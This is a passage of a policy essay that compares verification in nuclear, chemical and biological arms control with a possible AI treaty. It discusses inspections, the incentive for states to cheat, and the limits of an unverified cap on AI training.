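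In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds the nuclear record encouraging. Early nuclear inspections focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb, and Baker found no known major failure in the strongest versions. He recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly when they had the political will.

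Treaties do not automatically gain stronger inspections over time. BWC members learned about the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes in the 1990s and spent years negotiating inspections, but the convention still has none. A new AI agreement would be easier to strengthen if it gave inspectors some access from the start.

According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Inspectors got much better access in Syria after Assad fell, and foreign scientists reached Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed. But a change of government can also make arms control harder, as it did in Washington in 2001.

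### Did inspections make the difference?

Chemical weapons may have declined mainly because armies had little use for them. Vaynman and Volpe describe them as niche weapons that specialised units kept for narrow missions. If that is why they declined, the CWC's success is a poor guide to AI, which both companies and armies want very much.

This objection is strong, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union kept huge chemical stockpiles until late in the Cold War, and Assad's air force found chlorine useful enough to drop on towns for years. Low military value probably made governments willing to disarm, while inspections reassured them that others were disarming too. With only one such treaty, nobody can measure the two effects separately.

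The greater temptation to cheat on an AI agreement would require better checks. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent chance of success, raising the gain from cheating from 50 to 80 doubles the share of attempts inspectors need to detect, from one third to two thirds. Governments could also make the agreement more valuable to its members, which would give a potential cheat more to lose.

The BWC may be an example of a treaty that works without inspections. Guthrie, who has followed its meetings for years, notes in a CBW Events report that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty made these weapons illegal for nearly every country, and a government that wanted them had to hide the work from its own public as well as from other states.

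It is hard to know how many countries would have built germ weapons without the BWC. The United States had already renounced them, and many others may never have wanted them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is possible without inspections if the temptation to cheat is low enough. Most BWC members seem to meet that condition, but the Soviet Union built the largest germ weapons programme in history while it was a member.

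An unverified cap on AI training might also influence governments that already wanted to slow down. But large AI models do not carry the stigma of biological weapons, and a company that broke the cap could sell the resulting model. Governments that kept to the cap would have little protection against one that secretly broke it.
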